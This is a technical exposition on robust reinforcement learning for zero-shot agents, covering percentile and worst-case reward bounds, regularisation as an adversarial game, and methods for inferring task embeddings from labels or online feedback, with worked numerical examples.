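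$$\Pr\Big(J(z,r)\ \ge\ J(z,r_z)-q_\varepsilon\,\frac{\|d_\perp(\cdot,z)\|_\rho}{1-\gamma}\ \Big|\ z\Big)=1-\varepsilon .$$

For $\varepsilon=5\%$, $q_\varepsilon$ is 1.645, and the bound is the 5th percentile of the return.

In the three-place example, where the mean rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0 and each residual has variance 1, the bound varies with the penalty weight $\kappa$:

| $\kappa$ | Mean reward per step | Standard deviation | 5th percentile |
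|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.72 | −0.27 |
| 1.27 | 0.82 | 0.65 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.61 | −0.26 |
| very large | 0.6 | 0.58 | −0.35 |

The 5th percentile is highest, at −0.25, when $\kappa=1.27$. A penalty of 0.5 already achieves 95% of that improvement and lowers the mean only slightly. Above 1.27, expected reward drops so much that the 5th percentile falls too.

No division of time makes the 5th percentile of the reward positive. The chance of a negative reward is lowest, at 10%, when the agent spends 56% of its time at the first location and 44% at the second.

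Better information can protect the agent more than hedging does. In the corridor with $z=0.2$, the policy that walks right has an expected return of 3.4 and a 5th percentile of −19.3, a gap of 22.7. Hedging by covering all five states evenly gives the smallest standard deviation of any policy, but still leaves a gap of 16.4. A second feature that measures the reward in state 5 would cut the gap to 4.8, and the agent could still walk right.

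The classical source for such guarantees is Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, who ask for the highest return that a policy can reach with a given probability. If the rewards are Gaussian and the dynamics are known, the problem becomes

$$\max_d\ \ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[d(s)\,r_z(s)\big]-q_\varepsilon\,\|d_\perp\|_\rho$$

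over the achievable occupancy densities, written here for white noise. This is a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve on a finite set of states. For other distributions of rewards, the percentile problem is NP-hard in general.

The percentile objective and the variance penalty are closely related. A small change in the standard deviation $\sigma$ equals the change in the variance divided by $2\sigma$. The policy with the best percentile is therefore also the best policy for a variance penalty with

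$$\kappa=\frac{q_\varepsilon}{2\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is that policy's own standard deviation per step. In the three-place example, this is $1.645/(2\times0.648)=1.27$. The right $\kappa$ differs from one embedding to another, so a single penalty weight for all tasks does not give every user the same level of confidence.

The weight also depends on the unit of reward. If a designer switches from euros to cents, the mean and the standard deviation both grow 100-fold and the variance 10,000-fold. The percentile policy stays the same, but with a fixed $\kappa$ the variance penalty becomes 100 times as large relative to the mean.

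The 95% guarantee holds only if the prior is right. If the true residuals have twice the assumed standard deviation, the return falls below the stated bound 21% of the time instead of 5%. Errors in estimating $z$ would weaken the guarantee further.

### Every reward in an ellipsoid

The same formula gives a guarantee without probabilities. Suppose the true reward is $r_z+\delta$, where $\delta$ is any residual that leaves $z$ unchanged and has norm at most $k$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lowest possible reward per step is

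$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\rho\le k}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[d(s)\,(r_z(s)+\delta(s))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[d(s)\,r_z(s)\big]-k\,\|d_\perp\|_\rho .$$

These rewards form an ellipsoid around $r_z$, and the ellipsoid is longer in the directions of rare states. With $k=q_\varepsilon$, the worst case over the ellipsoid equals the percentile bound, so the same policy is best for both.

The minimum occurs when $\delta$ points in the opposite direction to $d_\perp$, so the worst-case reward is lowest where the agent spends unmeasured time. In the three-place example with $k=1.645$, the worst-case rewards for an agent that always stays in the first place are $(-0.64,0.8,0)$. If the agent divides its time 60 to 40 between the first two places, they are $(-0.37,-0.11,0)$. The damage is now spread over two places, and the agent loses 0.27 per step instead of 0.64.

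The guarantee can hold with 95% probability even when the ellipsoid contains far fewer than 95% of all rewards. In the three-place example, the ellipsoid with $k=1.645$ contains only 56% of them. The guarantee still holds because most rewards outside the ellipsoid are not bad for this particular policy. Some are unusually high in the places it visits, and others differ mainly in places it avoids.

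For the set to contain 95% of the rewards, $k$ would have to be 2.8 with three places and 11.2 with 100. A designer needs a set this large only if the bound has to hold for all policies at once. For a single policy, such a set would make the agent far more cautious than the stated probability requires.

### Priors that are not Gaussian

If only the mean and variance of the return are known, Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, still gives a bound. For any variable $X$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$,

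$$\Pr(X\le m-k\sigma)\le\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to $\varepsilon$ gives $k=\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, which is 4.36 when $\varepsilon=0.05$. The bounds in the three-place example fall to −3.36 for $\kappa=0$, −2.22 for $\kappa=0.5$ and −1.91 for $\kappa=2$.

No larger bound can hold for every distribution. For example, a reward of −3.36 with probability 5% and 1.23 with probability 95% has mean 1 and variance 1, and reaches the first bound exactly.

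*Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Nguyen, Lisser and Singh, 2022) uses this inequality to extend percentile optimisation. It looks for the policy with the best guarantee over all reward distributions with a given mean and covariance. The problem is again a second-order cone program, with Cantelli's constant in place of $q_\varepsilon$.

They also allow for errors in the prior. If the true covariance may be up to $c$ times the estimated one, the constant grows by a factor of $\sqrt c$. A designer who fears that the residuals have twice the assumed standard deviation would set $c=4$ and use 8.72 instead of 4.36.

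The bound can be far too low when rewards cannot be negative. With an unknown goal in the corridor, the policy that walks right has a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 15.4, so Cantelli's bound for 5% is −57, even though the return can never fall below 0. Nguyen and colleagues treat nonnegative rewards separately, but the resulting copositive programs are much harder to solve.

Chen and Bowling, in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, change the objective instead of restricting the prior. Their method needs only samples from the prior, and they describe it as a game:

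1. Chance draws $N$ possible environments.
2. An opponent picks the $k$ of them in which the agent's policy does worst.
3. The agent runs its policy in one of these, chosen at random, without knowing which.

With $k=N=1$, the score is the ordinary expected return. With $k=1$ and a large $N$, it approaches the worst case. If $N$ is large and $k$ is a fixed fraction of it, the score approaches the average over the worst fraction $k/N$ of cases, which, unlike a percentile, reflects how bad those cases are.

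With $k=1$ and $N=2$, the score for an unknown goal in the corridor is the expected value of the lower of two returns, one for each of two random goals. The policy that walks right scores 3.1 and the policy that covers all states evenly scores 10, though both have a mean return of 10.

Chen and Bowling solve the game with an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the policy against the opponent's best reply. Their bound on the number of rounds does not depend on how many choices the opponent has. A zero-shot agent would have to solve such a game for every $z$, using rewards drawn from those that share the embedding. Such rewards are easy to draw under white noise on a finite set of states, where a program can draw any reward and replace the part that the features capture with $r_z$.

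If the return is normally distributed, all these objectives take the form of the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation:

| Objective | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Expected lowest return of two draws | 0.56 |
| Expected lowest return of ten draws | 1.54 |
| 5th percentile | 1.64 |
| Average of the worst 5% | 2.06 |
| Cantelli's bound for 5% | 4.36 |

### Regularisation as a game against an adversary

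Many reinforcement learning methods add a term to the reward to make policies more varied. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proved that any concave objective of this kind is equivalent to a game in which an adversary changes the rewards and incurs a penalty determined by the objective. The resulting policy is optimal for the worst reward the adversary would choose.

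A penalty on squared occupancy gives a particularly simple cost. Let $\mu_i$ be the share of time the agent spends in place $i$. In the three-place example, the agent maximises $\sum_i r_i\mu_i-\kappa\sum_i\mu_i^2$, and the adversary pays $\frac{1}{4\kappa}\sum_i(r_i-r_i')^2$ to change the rewards from $r$ to $r'$. For any changed reward,

$$\sum_i r_i'\,\mu_i\ \ \ge\ \ \sum_i r_i\,\mu_i-\kappa\sum_i\mu_i^2-\frac{1}{4\kappa}\sum_i(r_i-r_i')^2 .$$

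For $\kappa=0.5$, the best penalised score is 0.66. The adversary's best choice is to lower the rewards from $(1,0.8,0)$ to $(0.4,0.4,0)$, a change of size 0.26. The agent then earns 0.4, which equals the bound of $0.66-0.26$. The training method for the variance penalty converges to these same rewards, so the reward that falls with use is the worst case the adversary can choose. The bound holds for changes of any size and weakens gradually as they grow, so the designer does not have to fix a set of possible changes in advance.

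Husain and colleagues also tested a more common form of regularisation, a bonus for the entropy of the policy's actions. They trained agents on a falsified reward and scored them on the true one. In Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pole upright, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which made poor positions look better. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they added about 3 to every reward of 0 or less.

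Moderate entropy improved the true score in both environments, but performance deteriorated at an entropy weight of 1 in Pendulum and 2.5 in HalfCheetah. This supports the idea that some randomness protects against a wrong reward, but Husain and colleagues chose the false rewards by hand, so those rewards may not belong to the class that the theory covers. Entropy can also make training more stable, which could raise scores without making the policy more robust.

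### Which rewards entropy covers

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the exact set of changed rewards for which such a guarantee holds. They penalise the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from a reference policy $\pi_0$, with weight $\eta$. If $\pi_0$ is uniform, this leads to the same policy as an entropy bonus. The adversary may lower the reward of action $a$ in state $s$ by $\Delta(s,a)$, where a negative number means an increase, as long as

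$$\sum_a\pi_0(a|s)\,e^{\Delta(s,a)/\eta}\le1\quad\text{in every state}.$$

For every such change to the reward, the agent's return is at least its penalised score on the original reward. The worst change is $\Delta(s,a)=\eta\log\big(\pi(a|s)/\pi_0(a|s)\big)$, which lowers the rewards of actions that the agent is more likely to take than $\pi_0$ is, and raises the rewards of actions that it is less likely to take.

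Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions with rewards of 1.1 and 0.8:

| Weight $\eta$ | Chance of choosing the better action | Guaranteed reward | Limit on the drop in one action's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 51% | 0.95 | 6.9 |

A larger weight protects against larger changes but lowers the guaranteed reward. For $\eta=1$, the worst change makes both actions worth 0.96, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

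The guarantee covers a fall in one action's reward only if another action's reward rises. For $\eta=1$, a drop of 0.5 in the first reward is within the set only if the second rises by at least 1.05. If both fall, even by 0.01, the guarantee does not apply.

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) had earlier used entropy instead of the divergence and obtained the same constraint without $\pi_0$. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the set of rewards this constraint permits excludes the original reward and allows only increases to it.

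This is because the entropy bonus counts towards the guaranteed value. In the example with $\eta=1$, the bonus raises the score to 1.65, but neither action is worth more than 1.1, so the original reward cannot satisfy that guarantee. Subtracting a constant turns the entropy bonus into the divergence penalty without changing the policy, and makes the guarantee meaningful. It also removes an odd implication of the earlier analysis, that more regularisation could make a policy less robust.

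Eysenbach and Levine (2019) proved a result in the other direction. For any set of reward functions, there is a single reward function whose entropy-regularised optimal policy is also optimal for the worst case in the set. They use the reward $\log\pi^*(a|s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the robust policy. The same construction lets Soft Forward-Backward reproduce a given stochastic policy. But writing down this reward requires knowing $\pi^*$ already, so the theorem doesn't remove the need to find it.

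### Random actions or time in many states

Ollivier's rewards depend only on the state, so a change in the reward at a state is the same for every action available there. The constraint for action entropy then reduces to $e^{\Delta(s)/\eta}\le1$, which allows no decrease in the reward. The guarantee therefore does not cover the case that matters most here, where a state's reward turns out to be lower than its posterior mean.

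A penalty on the occupancy measure can cover it. If the agent instead pays for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its occupancy measure $\mu$ from a reference $\mu_0$, the constraint for rewards that depend only on the state becomes

$$\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,e^{\Delta(s)/\eta}\le1 .$$

Now the reward in one state can fall if the reward in another rises. The squared penalty's bound also applies when all rewards fall.

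Random actions and an even spread over states are separate properties. An agent that always steps clockwise around a ring of twelve places never acts randomly, but it spends almost equal time in each place if $\gamma$ is close to 1. An agent that stays in one place and presses one of two equivalent buttons at random has the highest possible action entropy there, but its whole return depends on the reward in that place.

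Random actions can still help if they take the agent to different states. But an entropy bonus does not depend on how uncertain each state's reward is, so a designer worried about the residual reward should penalise conditional variance, or at least the occupancy measure.

### The least favourable prior

A worst-case guarantee may seem incompatible with a Bayesian approach, but the minimax theorem connects them. For a closed and bounded set $\mathcal R$ of rewards on a finite set of states,

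$$\max_\pi\min_{r\in\mathcal R}J(\pi,r)=\min_{\beta'}\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\beta'}J(\pi,r),$$

where $J(\pi,r)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, which may be random, and $\beta'$ ranges over all priors on $\mathcal R$. The prior that attains the minimum on the right is called least favourable, because even the best policy for it earns as little as possible. The robust policy is one of the optimal policies for this prior.

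In the hall, the least favourable prior can assign probability 1 to the left room giving $-2$. The best response is then to go right, which earns 0.99 per step.

Knowing the least favourable prior is not always enough to find the robust policy. In the three-place example with $k=1.645$, the best guarantee is −0.25, which the agent reaches by spending 49%, 41% and 10% of its time in the three places. The least favourable reward is −0.25 in every place, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that always stays in place 1 and guarantees only −0.64.

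A designer therefore cannot get robust policies just by training on the zero-shot loss with a harsher prior. As with the variance penalty, the reward must keep changing in response to the policy during training.

*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* proposes a compromise between assuming a single prior and optimising only for the worst case. The designer specifies nested sets of parameters and the probability that each set contains the true parameters. The agent then maximises its expected return under the worst distribution consistent with these probabilities. It therefore need not treat an extreme reward as certain when the designer has given that reward only a small probability.

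### A set of policies for the worst reward

Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward*, study an agent that sees the reward before it acts but has only a few policies to choose from. They assume that every reward is exactly a weighted sum of known features, $w^\top\varphi$, with a weight vector $w$ of length at most 1. The agent picks whichever policy in its set has the highest expected return for $w$. They want a set that does as well as possible for the worst $w$, and build it step by step:

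1. Train one policy for a random $w$.
2. Find the $w$ for which the best policy in the current set earns least.
3. Train a new policy for this $w$.
4. Add it to the set if it earns more than the existing policies do, and repeat from step 2. Otherwise stop.

The second step is a convex problem and takes little compute compared with training a policy. Zahavy and colleagues proved that every added policy strictly improves the worst case, and that when the algorithm stops, no single additional policy could improve it further.

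In a grid of 100 cells containing several kinds of item, where $w$ gives the value of each kind, the method achieved a better worst case than policies trained for random rewards or for one feature at a time. It also did better on average over 500 random test rewards, although it does not optimise that average. It needed four policies to reach a mean score of 0.1, while the two simpler methods needed seven and nine. On six simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, the worst case improved as the set of policies grew, and the policies included different ways of moving and several static poses.

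These gains suggest that training for bad cases can produce a useful variety of policies. But the worst-case score can be a poor measure of quality. If each feature marks one of $d$ groups of states, the agent's shares of time in the groups add up to 1. A reward of $-1/\sqrt d$ in every group then yields $-1/\sqrt d$ whatever the agent does, so no set of policies can have a better worst case.

A single policy that ignores the reward and spends equal time in every group has the same worst case as an agent that always goes to the best group. With two groups, both earn −0.71 per step in the worst case, because the worst reward is the same in both groups. Averaged over all rewards of length 1, the policy that ignores the reward earns 0 per step and the agent that chooses earns 0.45. The agent that chooses also has no regret, while the other policy can miss up to 0.71 per step.

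The method also addresses a different problem from the variance penalty, because Zahavy and colleagues assume that the features represent every reward exactly and so leave out the residual reward. A zero-shot agent that has learned an optimal policy for every $z$ already has the best possible worst case for such rewards, but it can still fail when its features don't fully represent the reward.

Chen and Bowling point out that worst-case analysis makes no sense for a prior with unbounded rewards. The residual has this problem under white noise, because the reward in any unmeasured place could be arbitrarily low. The designer therefore has to limit the worst case to a bounded set of residuals and choose the size of that set. If the set is too large, the agent gives up return to protect itself against very unlikely rewards.

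When only the rewards are uncertain, Xu and Mannor's method computes every efficient compromise between performance on the expected model and performance in the worst case, so the level of caution does not have to be fixed in advance. For the three places with $k=1.645$, it would show that the agent can raise its mean reward from 0.82 to 0.92 by accepting a guarantee 0.02 lower than the best.

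## When the reward must be estimated at test time

The guarantees against unfavourable rewards assume that the agent knows its embedding $z$ exactly. In practice, it estimates $z$ from a limited number of labelled states, using features and policies that it has learned only approximately. How the agent should treat the resulting uncertainty depends on whether it will see any rewards once it starts to act.

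### The exact guarantee

Touati and Ollivier proved that a forward-backward representation contains an optimal policy for every bounded reward function, without assuming any prior. The proof requires two conditions for every embedding $z$, state $s$, action $a$ and later state $s'$:

$$\pi_z(s)\in\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z,\qquad F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')=m^{\pi_z}(s,a,s').$$

Here $m^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')$ is the expected discounted time that $\pi_z$ spends in $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, relative to the data distribution. If the agent also computes $z=\mathbb{E}_\rho[rB]$ exactly, $\pi_z$ is optimal for $r$ from every starting state. With successor features, the guarantee holds only for rewards that are exact weighted sums of the features.

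Three things break these guarantees in practice:

- **Rewards outside the span of the features.** No weighted sum $\varphi^\top z$ equals the reward. For forward-backward representations, the same problem appears as an inexact product $F^\top B$, because an exact one can need as many dimensions as there are states (or state-action pairs, if $B$ also depends on the action).
- **Few or noisy labels.** The agent computes an average over a sample of states instead of the whole data distribution.
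- **Imperfect training.** The networks mispredict where a policy will go, or the policy does not take the best action.

Zheng and colleagues respond with a less ambitious, one-step variant. It learns only which states the policy that collected the data will visit, then improves on that policy once for each reward. This gives the networks a fixed target to learn, but Di Ventura and colleagues point out that the resulting policy may not be optimal.

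### From reward errors to lost return

Suppose the agent acts optimally for an estimate $\hat r$ of the true reward $r$. Replacing one reward by the other changes the return of any policy by at most the largest error in a single state, divided by $1-\gamma$. The agent may overrate its own policy $\hat\pi$ by this amount and underrate the best policy $\pi^*$ by the same amount, so the error counts twice:

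$$J(\pi^*,r)-J(\hat\pi,r)\ \le\ \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s|r(s)-\hat r(s)|.$$

In the five-state corridor with $z=0.2$, the agent's reward estimate is $(-0.4,-0.2,0,0.2,0.4)$. If the true reward is 2 in state 4, the largest error is 1.8 and the bound on the agent's loss is 36. The agent loses 16.2 because it walks past state 4. If the true reward is 1 in state 5, the bound is 12, but the agent loses nothing.

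Di Ventura and colleagues add the effect of imperfect training. If $\psi$ denotes the exact successor features of the optimal policy for $\varphi^\top z$, and $\hat\psi$ the learned ones, a bound on the lost return is

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_s|r(s)-\varphi(s)^\top z|+\max_{s,a}\big|(\psi(s,a)-\hat\psi(s,a))^\top z\big|\Big).$$

The paper omits the factor $2/(1-\gamma)$ that the bound needs on the training error. Suppose an agent has two actions, with rewards of 1 and 0.8 per step, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Taking the worse action once and then returning to the better one lowers the return by only 0.2, so errors of just over 0.1 in the predicted returns can reverse the ranking. The agent then takes the worse action at every step and loses 2 in total discounted return, about 20 times the prediction error.

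For forward-backward representations, the bound depends on how far $F^\top B$ is from the true visiting times, multiplied by the largest reward. It has no separate term for reward error.

Di Ventura and colleagues compared these sources of error in a four-room grid with 104 cells, small enough to compute every term. With successor features, the reward error disappeared once there were enough features to represent every reward, but the successor features became harder to learn. Forward-backward representations had no reward error, but with few dimensions their product fitted the visiting times poorly. The total error was similar for all the methods.

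### Small average errors

Least squares minimises the average squared error over the data, whereas the bounds above depend on the largest error in any state. The occupancy density $d$ connects the two. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in a policy's predicted reward per step is at most

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[d(s)(\hat r(s)-r(s))]\big|\ \le\ \|d\|_\rho\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}(\hat r(s)-r(s))^2}.$$

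Suppose the root-mean-square error is 0.05. A policy that stays in a state holding 1% of the data has a density relative to the data of 100 there and 0 elsewhere, so $\|d\|_\rho=10$ and its predicted reward can be wrong by up to 0.5 per step. This happens if all the error is in that state, since $0.01\times0.5^2=0.05^2$. A policy that visits states as often as the data does has $\|d\|_\rho=1$, so its predicted reward can be wrong by at most 0.05 per step.

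A return-maximising agent tends to choose just such a concentrated policy, and an overestimated reward makes a state more likely to be its destination.

A penalty on the variance of $d$ over states limits this error, because $\|d\|_\rho^2=1+\mathrm{Var}_\rho(d)$. For example, if the variance is at most 3, the predicted reward is wrong by at most 0.1 per step. The argument is the same as for the worst reward in an ellipsoid, but here the designer can estimate the error by checking $\varphi^\top z$ against labelled states that the regression did not use.

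### Which states to label

An agent with $m$ features has only $m$ numbers to estimate. If the reward lies in the span of the features and the labels are exact, $m$ well-chosen states are enough. Noise makes the choice of states more important. In the corridor, the least-squares estimate of $z$ from a set of labelled states is $\sum r\varphi/\sum\varphi^2$. If the labels have independent noise with standard deviation 1, the estimate has standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\sum\varphi^2}$.

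| States labelled, once each | Standard deviation of $z$ with noisy labels | $z$ from exact labels, if the reward is 2 in state 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.71 | 1 |
| All five | 0.32 | 0.2 |

Labelling the two ends is almost as good as labelling all five states when the position feature can represent the reward. A label in state 3 adds nothing, because the feature is zero there. But if the feature cannot represent the reward, as in the last column, $z$ depends on which states the user labels, even without noise. Repeating the same labels would reduce the effect of noise but not this dependence.

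### Task inference beyond least squares

The standard bound can be far too pessimistic because an error in the reward matters only if it changes what the agent does. Tu and colleagues proved a bound that takes this into account:

$$J(\pi^*,r)-J(\hat\pi,r)\ \le\ \|\Delta M\|_1\,\max_s|r(s)-\hat r(s)|,$$

where $\|\Delta M\|_1$ adds up, over all states, the differences between the discounted times that the two policies spend there. (It uses the starting state for which this sum is largest.) The times for each policy add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $\|\Delta M\|_1$ is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ and the new bound is never worse than the standard one.

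The proof notes that switching from $\pi^*$ to $\hat\pi$ cannot lower the return under $\hat r$, because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat r$. Any loss under $r$ must therefore come from states where the reward estimate is wrong and the two policies spend different amounts of time. In the corridor with a reward of 1 in state 5, the policies are identical and the bound is 0. With a reward of 2 in state 4 and a start in state 3, $\hat\pi$ spends 8.1 more discounted steps in state 5 and 8.1 fewer in state 4. This gives a bound of $16.2\times1.8=29.2$, compared with 36 for the earlier bound.

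Least squares reduces the reward error but ignores which states come out highest. In the following example, ten states have two features each, and the agent can go to any state and stay there:

| | Number of states | Features | True reward | Least-squares estimate | Estimate with $z=(0.6,\,0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best state | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Second-best state | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
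| Other states | 8 | (0, 1) | −0.2 | −0.16 | 0.10 |
| Total squared error | | | | 0.23 | 0.82 |

With least squares, the eight ordinary states push the second coordinate of $z$ below zero. This ranks the best state below the second-best, so the agent earns 0.5 per step. The other embedding fits the rewards much worse, but it ranks the states correctly and the agent earns 1 per step.

Minimising $\|\Delta M\|_1$ directly would require knowing the optimal policy. Tu and colleagues therefore use the ranking of rewards as a substitute, which they describe as an empirical observation without a theoretical guarantee. Their method, BLS, divides the labelled states into a high-reward set $G$ and the rest, $N$. It starts from the least-squares embedding $z_{\text{LS}}$ and takes 500 gradient steps, about a second of computation, to reduce

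$$\log\sum_{s\in G}e^{-\varphi(s)^\top z}+\log\sum_{s\in N}e^{\varphi(s)^\top z}+c\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\big(\varphi(s)^\top z-\varphi(s)^\top z_{\text{LS}}\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term mainly raises the lowest estimates in $G$, and the second lowers the highest estimates in $N$. The last term keeps the new estimates close to the least-squares ones.

They tested BLS with five kinds of features on nine navigation and manipulation domains from OGBench, where only goal states carry the highest reward. Two of the feature types have not appeared here before: ICVF, learned from recordings without action labels, and HILP, in which distances between features approximate travel times. The table shows average success rates:

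| Features | Least squares | BLS |
|---|---|---|
| Laplacian eigenfunctions | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |

With camera images as input, the gains were smaller, and ICVF barely improved. On 20 control tasks with dense rewards, the average return rose from 563 to 619. For the simulated humanoid, the average score across five separately trained models rose from 50% to 65% of an expert's return. A simpler change, weighting each state in the average by $e^{10r}$, reached 61%, and BLS raised that to 70%. Much of the gain for the humanoid therefore comes from giving high rewards more weight, regardless of the method used.

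Adding features did not solve the problem. In a maze with HILP features, increasing the number of dimensions from 50 to 500 lowered the success rate of least squares from 74% to 9% and that of BLS from 88% to 80%. Tu and colleagues kept the number of labels fixed, so the drops could reflect worse features, a harder estimation problem, or both. Either way, more dimensions can hurt an agent even though, in theory, they leave less of the reward undetermined.

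BLS improves the expected return on a user-labelled reward, but it does not make the agent more cautious. For dense rewards, $G$ consists of the 5% of labelled states with the highest rewards. If the labels were noisy, this set would include states whose labels were high only because of the noise, and BLS would push the agent towards them.

### Learning the reward by acting

Sometimes nobody can label states in advance, for instance when the reward is a person's reaction to what a robot has just done. The agent must then learn the reward while acting. Rupf and colleagues' method for this, OpTI-BFM, keeps the pretrained policies fixed and updates only the embedding.

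After each step, the agent fits the rewards it has seen so far by least squares, with a small penalty on the length of $z$. With a penalty weight of 1, as in most of their experiments, the estimate is

$$\hat z=V^{-1}\sum_i\varphi(s_i)\,r_i,\qquad V=I+\sum_i\varphi(s_i)\varphi(s_i)^\top.$$

The matrix $V$ records how much the agent has learned about each direction in feature space. The true embedding lies with high probability in a confidence ellipsoid around the estimate,

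$$\big\{w:\ (w-\hat z)^\top V(w-\hat z)\le b^2\big\},$$

which is narrow in directions the agent has often observed and wide in the others. The number $b$ sets its size.

The agent then acts on the most favourable possibility in the ellipsoid. For each candidate $z'$, it predicts the features that $\pi_{z'}$ will collect, $\psi(s,z')$, and gives the candidate the highest return that any $w$ in the ellipsoid would allow:

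$$\max_w\,w^\top\psi(s,z')=\hat z^\top\psi(s,z')+b\,\sqrt{\psi(s,z')^\top V^{-1}\psi(s,z')}.$$

The first term is the estimated return, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty. The agent chooses the policy with the highest total, follows it for one step, observes the reward and repeats the calculation. In practice, it compares 128 random candidate policies, so each step takes about five times as long as running a policy alone.

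For example, suppose two features mark whether the agent is in the left or the right room, and $b=1$. The agent has spent eight steps in the left room, earned a reward of 0.5 on each, and never visited the right one. Per step, the left room scores $0.44+0.33=0.78$ and the right room $0+1=1$, so the agent goes right. If it earns nothing on its first step there, the right room's score falls to 0.71 and the agent returns to the left room. If it earns 1, the score rises to 1.21 and the agent stays.

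Rupf and colleagues prove that the expected regret over $n$ episodes is at most of order $m\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $m$ is the number of features. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks at least as fast as $m/\sqrt n$, up to the same factors. As long as the true embedding is in the ellipsoid, the optimistic score is at least as high as the best possible return. The regret in an episode is then limited by the agent's uncertainty about the return of the policy it chose, and running that policy reduces this uncertainty.

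The proof makes strong assumptions:

- The successor features and policies are exact.
- The reward is a weighted sum of the features, plus independent noise with mean zero.
- The agent finds the candidate with the highest score.
- The features and the true embedding have bounded length.
- The agent changes its embedding only at the start of an episode.

If the features cannot represent the reward, the bound gains a term proportional to $n$. Errors in the successor features add a term of order $n^{3/2}$. The bound then no longer implies that the agent approaches the best policy.

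OpTI-BFM worked well in experiments that violate several of these assumptions. Rupf and colleagues tested it on a forward-backward model with 50 dimensions, using four tasks each for the simulated robots Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. It matched an oracle that computed $z$ from 50,000 labelled states within five episodes, or 5,000 steps. Changing the embedding at every step improved performance faster than changing it once per episode, although the regret bound covers only the once-per-episode version.

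Learning is this fast partly because each step provides a reward, so a single episode yields 1,000 observations for estimating 50 numbers. On easier tasks, the agent did as well with less than a tenth of the reward labels when it requested one only if the state would shrink the ellipsoid enough. Noise slowed learning, especially when its standard deviation was ten times the largest reward, which slowed it severely.

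The oracle uses the same features and policies, so an agent that matches it may still not have found the best policy for the task. Rupf and colleagues also increased the part of the reward that the features do not capture. The results were noisy, but OpTI-BFM appeared to lose somewhat more performance than the oracle on some tasks, possibly because it uses the features both to choose where to go and to estimate the reward from what it observes.

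Bagot, Lefort and Matignon developed a nearly identical rule and tested it on a 9-by-9 grid. With noisy rewards, the agent could follow the optimal policy after about 100 to 150 steps. They set the bonus weight by hand, keeping it at 1 for the first 50 steps and reducing it to 0 by step 150. They bounded the regret by the sum of the bonuses but did not determine how fast that sum grows.

In the pictures of exploration where each feature marked a block of nine cells, the agent visited the blocks efficiently but had no reason to reach their far corners, because every cell in a block counted the same. The test rewards were constant within each block, but if the reward varied inside one, the agent could stop exploring without seeing the best cell.

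### Optimism or caution

OpTI-BFM adds a bonus for uncertainty, whereas a variance penalty subtracts a cost for it. Bagot and colleagues show how closely the bonus is related to variance. If the labels have independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the regression has no penalty on the length of $z$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat z^\top\psi\big)=\sigma^2\,\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi .$$

The bonus is therefore a multiple of the standard deviation of the estimated return. A cautious agent could use the same quantity with a minus sign, and its choice in the example with two rooms would reverse:

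| | Familiar left room | Unvisited right room |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward per step | 0.44 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.33 | 1 |
| Optimistic score (sum) | 0.78 | 1 |
| Cautious score (difference) | 0.11 | −1 |

Which score is appropriate depends on what happens after the choice. In the earlier example of a hall between two rooms, the left room returns 36 or −18 per episode with equal probability, and the right room returns 8.91 for certain. Suppose the agent runs for ten episodes with the same reward function and sees what it earns:

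| Plan | Total if the left room is good | Total if the left room is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 360 | −180 | 90 |
| Always right | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Left once, then whichever room is better | 360 | 62.2 | 211.1 |

Trying the left room can lower the total reward by at most 26.9 compared with always going right, however many episodes follow, while the possible gain grows with every episode. Optimism suits this situation because a bad result is temporary and the agent learns from it. When the agent makes repeated attempts without learning, by contrast, a random policy helps only because the agent cannot remember its failures.

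An agent that has only one episode and receives no feedback cannot learn anything it could use later. The return from the left room has a standard deviation of 27, so with $b=1$ an optimistic agent would value the room at 36 and choose it even over a certain 35. A user who wants to avoid large losses should instead penalise the uncertainty. Caution can also be right when the agent receives feedback, if one bad attempt would cause damage to the robot or an injury that later episodes could not make up for.

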